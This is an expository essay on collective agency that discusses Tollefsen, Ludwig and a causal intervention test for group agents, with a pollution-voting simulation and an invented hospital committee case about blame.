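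In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argues that certain groups are literally agents with beliefs and intentions, and that social scientists have good reasons to accept explanations that refer to them. She doesn't require a group to have any particular procedure to count as an agent.

Her approach resembles Dennett's intentional stance. According to a review of her book *Groups as Agents*, we assume that an agent can assess whether its attitudes are true and consistent, and then "attribute to the agent intentional states that a rational agent ought to have". In *Interpreting Organizations* she adds that an agent needs a rational point of view that it deliberates from and can answer for. A hospital board that gives reasons for its budget and corrects it when two parts conflict seems to have such a point of view. A crowd leaving a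 stadium has none, even if we can predict which exit most people will use.

Others think that talk of a group's beliefs is useful but false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of saying that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates ought to remain low. It replies that holding organisations responsible, as in lawsuits against tobacco companies, seems to presuppose that they literally have beliefs and intentions. That reply is weak, because a maritime court can seize and sell a ship to settle a claim against the ship itself, and nobody infers that ships have beliefs. A better reply is that someone who calls the Federal Reserve's beliefs a fiction still has to explain why we can predict its decisions by assuming it has them.

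A more serious objection to Tollefsen is that her view may allow too many agents. *Can Fictional Superhuman Agents have Mental States?* (2017) points out that she relies on how people ordinarily talk about groups, and asks whether superhuman agents might then have mental states too. For example, villagers may say that a river spirit is angry. Tollefsen could answer that an attribution must help explain what the supposed agent does. Attributing anger to the spirit may help us predict that the villagers will leave offerings, but it won't help us predict a flood.

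Groups with identical members can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a village's five councillors are also the five trustees of its school. As councillors they decide to build houses on a field, but as trustees they decide to oppose the plan. If we only watch what the five people do, we may not be able to tell which body wants the houses. We could find out from the minutes, which Tollefsen could count as conduct to be interpreted. But this case is easier for functionalists, who define a group's attitudes by the part they play in its internal workings. They can separate the two bodies by what the members know they decided in each role.

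### Ludwig on what the members do

In two books published in 2016 and 2017, Kirk Ludwig argues that we can explain group action without any agent besides the members. On his analysis, "the crew built the house" means roughly that everyone in the crew contributed to building the house and nobody else did. They built it together intentionally if each of them intended to contribute according to a plan they shared, and each of these intentions belongs to an individual person.

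Some evidence suggests that people form such intentions very early in life. In experiments that Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello published in 2006, an adult stopped partway through a joint game. Toddlers often tried to get the adult to start again, but the three young chimpanzees they tested never did. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), Spiegel contrasts Tomasello's account of how individuals coordinate their intentions with List and Pettit's theory, and asks whether groups really exist.

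Ludwig's analysis seems to fit a building crew better than a large company, which can raise its prices when only two of its 10,000 employees know about the decision. Ludwig answers that the others have accepted a role for somebody who acts on the company's behalf. If the pricing director changes the prices in that role, the company counts as changing them, much as a lawyer's signature can bind a client. Ludwig can explain the employees' safety guard similarly, since each of them intended to abide by the result of the vote.

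Explaining a group's behaviour by its members' intentions works, but the explanation can become very long. If a hospital has treated poor patients for a century, an account of its members' intentions has to start again with each generation of staff. "The hospital aims to treat the poor" covers the whole century and may also predict what the next generation will do. Ludwig could accept that the shorter explanation is convenient and still deny that the hospital is an agent in addition to its members.

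### A test that uses interventions

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose testing whether a detailed model of a group, in which each member decides separately, can be replaced by a simpler model with one goal-directed decision-maker. The simpler model has to predict how the group would respond to interventions, such as a tax on some members, as well as what it does now. The test doesn't depend on what members think about each other.

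The test needs two translations. The first, τ, turns detailed outcomes into simpler ones, for example a thousand votes into one decision. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the members into an intervention in the simpler model. For every intervention y that ω covers, the test requires that

τ(outcomes of the detailed model after y) = outcomes of the simpler model after ω(y)

Both models give the probabilities of the possible outcomes. If the members could settle into more than one stable pattern, the simpler model must allow the same patterns. Jørgensen and colleagues also call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances, because otherwise a constant objective would fit anything.

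A group can fail this test even when its members share a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues give an abstract example that we can apply to two doctors choosing between an old and a new system for patient records. Both doctors value the outcome at 2 if they both use the new system, 1 if they both use the old one and 0 if they use different ones. If both use the old system, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new system, so modelling the pair as one agent leaves out an outcome that can happen. The pair would pass if each doctor chose assuming the other would follow.

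A pair can also be judged as an agent when neither part has the goal of the whole. In one common design for learning programs, a part called the actor picks the action that another part, the critic, rates highest. The critic's only task is to predict how much reward each action will bring. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a simple one-step version, a single agent that maximises reward is a valid model of the two parts together.

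They also prove that if each part of a group always follows the same policy, whatever happens elsewhere, the parts can't combine into a non-trivial agent. For example, a licensing office whose clerks apply fixed rules won't adapt if its licences begin to cause accidents, unless it includes a manager who can rewrite the rules.

The proof also requires that every change one can make in the simpler model correspond to some change in the detailed one, and that the simpler model not merge pieces of information that the decision depends on. Suppose the clerks always approve applicants from the town and refuse those from the countryside, but the simpler model records only that somebody applied. If a new bus route brings in more applicants from the countryside, the approval rate will fall, and the office will seem to have become stricter although no clerk has changed a rule.

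### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To show how the test could work in practice, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d differ from one citizen to another. Polluting benefits the citizen at first, but the benefit from each extra unit falls, and everybody suffers from the total. The interventions reduced citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might.

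The simpler model replaced each country with one agent that had a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 1,000 interventions to work out how changes in the citizens' preferences should change the countries' preferences. They then tested it on 500 new ones. Their baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without any intervention.

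They compared three ways of voting. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences and make payments designed to give them no reason to lie, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country chooses the middle vote. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

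| Voting method | Baseline error | Error with one agent per country | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

The first result was almost certain in advance because the citizens' utility functions add up to another function of the same form, so a country that maximises the total is exactly the kind of agent in the simpler model. The remaining error came from imperfect learning. The median result is more informative because a tax can change which citizen casts the middle vote, so the country might not have responded like a single agent.

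When a country's dictator is drawn at random, the country's objective changes with every draw. The baseline error was nearly four times as large as in the other cases, which suggests that most of the error came from not knowing who would be drawn. The single-agent model did worse than the baseline, so the network had learned nothing useful about the interventions. If we knew who the dictator was, we could predict the country's choice from that person's preferences, but the country would then have no goal of its own.

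The simulation assumes that every citizen responds in the best possible way to everyone else, and that the countries have already settled into a stable pattern, so it doesn't cover how they get there. Jørgensen and colleagues also assume that the interventions change how much a country wants to pollute but not how much weight it gives to the world total. They know this is true only for the first voting method. They present the example as a proof of concept and say they chose simplicity over realism, so the results aren't estimates for real countries.

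### Predicting, blaming and trusting a group

To predict what a group will do, we need a model that has already worked under the kinds of change we expect. The drivers in Pigou's example would probably pass Jørgensen and colleagues' test, because we can predict how traffic responds to a faster road by modelling the drivers as a single agent minimising Φ. But we can't give the drivers as a group a reason to use the other road and expect the group to consider it.

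Blame requires more. In a 2007 article, Pettit gave three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice between options that differ in value, be able to judge which is better, and have enough control to act on that judgement. The drivers as a group fail the second condition, and so does an ant colony, even if selection has given it group adaptations. A hospital may meet all three if its board can receive evidence of harm, discuss it and change what the staff do.

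A group can be an agent and still misrepresent its aims. To trust its stated goal, we need evidence that the goal has affected its decisions when another choice would have paid better, and some reason to expect this to continue. A hospital that kept its free clinic open through three years of losses has given better evidence than one that opened a clinic when it had money to spare. Published reasons are weaker evidence because, as the example of the dishonest judge shows, a group may give a reason for its decision that most of its members don't believe.

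### A ward that reopened

In this invented case, a hospital closes a ward after an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a lung infection usually caught from contaminated water. Under its rules, the ward can reopen once the safety committee has agreed that the water is clean, the ventilation works and there are enough trained nurses. The three members vote on each point by secret ballot, several weeks apart, as the reports arrive.

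| | Water clean? | Ventilation works? | Enough nurses? | Safe to reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiologist | no | yes | yes | no |
| Engineer | yes | no | yes | no |
| Head nurse | yes | yes | no | no |
| Committee | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each member reads the reports carefully, votes honestly and is outvoted once. Each then assumes that the other two think the ward is safe, and accepts that they may be right, so nobody learns that all three had thought it unsafe. The ward reopens, the water turns out to be contaminated, and four patients die.

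The rule was riskier than it looked. If the committee has an 85 per cent chance of being right about each point it approves, and its errors are independent, its chance of being right about all three is 0.85³, or about 61 per cent.

One argument for blaming the hospital is that otherwise nobody would be to blame for a decision we would condemn if one person had made it. Organisations could even divide up their decisions to avoid blame. The hospital also seems to meet Pettit's conditions. It had a choice that mattered, its own ballots were evidence that no member thought the ward safe, and it could have required a final vote on the whole question.

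Someone who shares Ludwig's view would look for a person at fault, such as whoever wrote the rule. If that person was careless, we can blame them, and if they were as reasonable as the committee, the deaths were a terrible accident. This is a good reply if one person wrote the rule last year, but it is less satisfying if the rule grew out of thirty years of sensible amendments, because the hospital could have reviewed the whole rule even though no single author had reason to.

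Punishing the hospital may also harm people who did nothing wrong, since a large fine would leave less money for nurses and patients. A court could instead order the hospital to compensate the families and change its rule. Critics of group responsibility can reply that this requires only legal liability, and that moral blame adds nothing useful. Some also object that if organisations can make moral judgements and control their actions, they should have the right to vote, which most people would find absurd. A defender could answer that the right to vote also depends on having a life that the laws can make better or worse.

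The case for compensation and a new rule doesn't depend on whether the hospital is morally to blame, since it ran the ward and can prevent the same mistake. Moral blame is harder to justify for the first deaths, because the hospital had no procedure for comparing the ballots and nobody had noticed that it needed one. If the families then showed the ballots to the board, and a year later the hospital reopened another ward under the same rule, it would be much harder to excuse the hospital, though by then the board members would be at fault as well.
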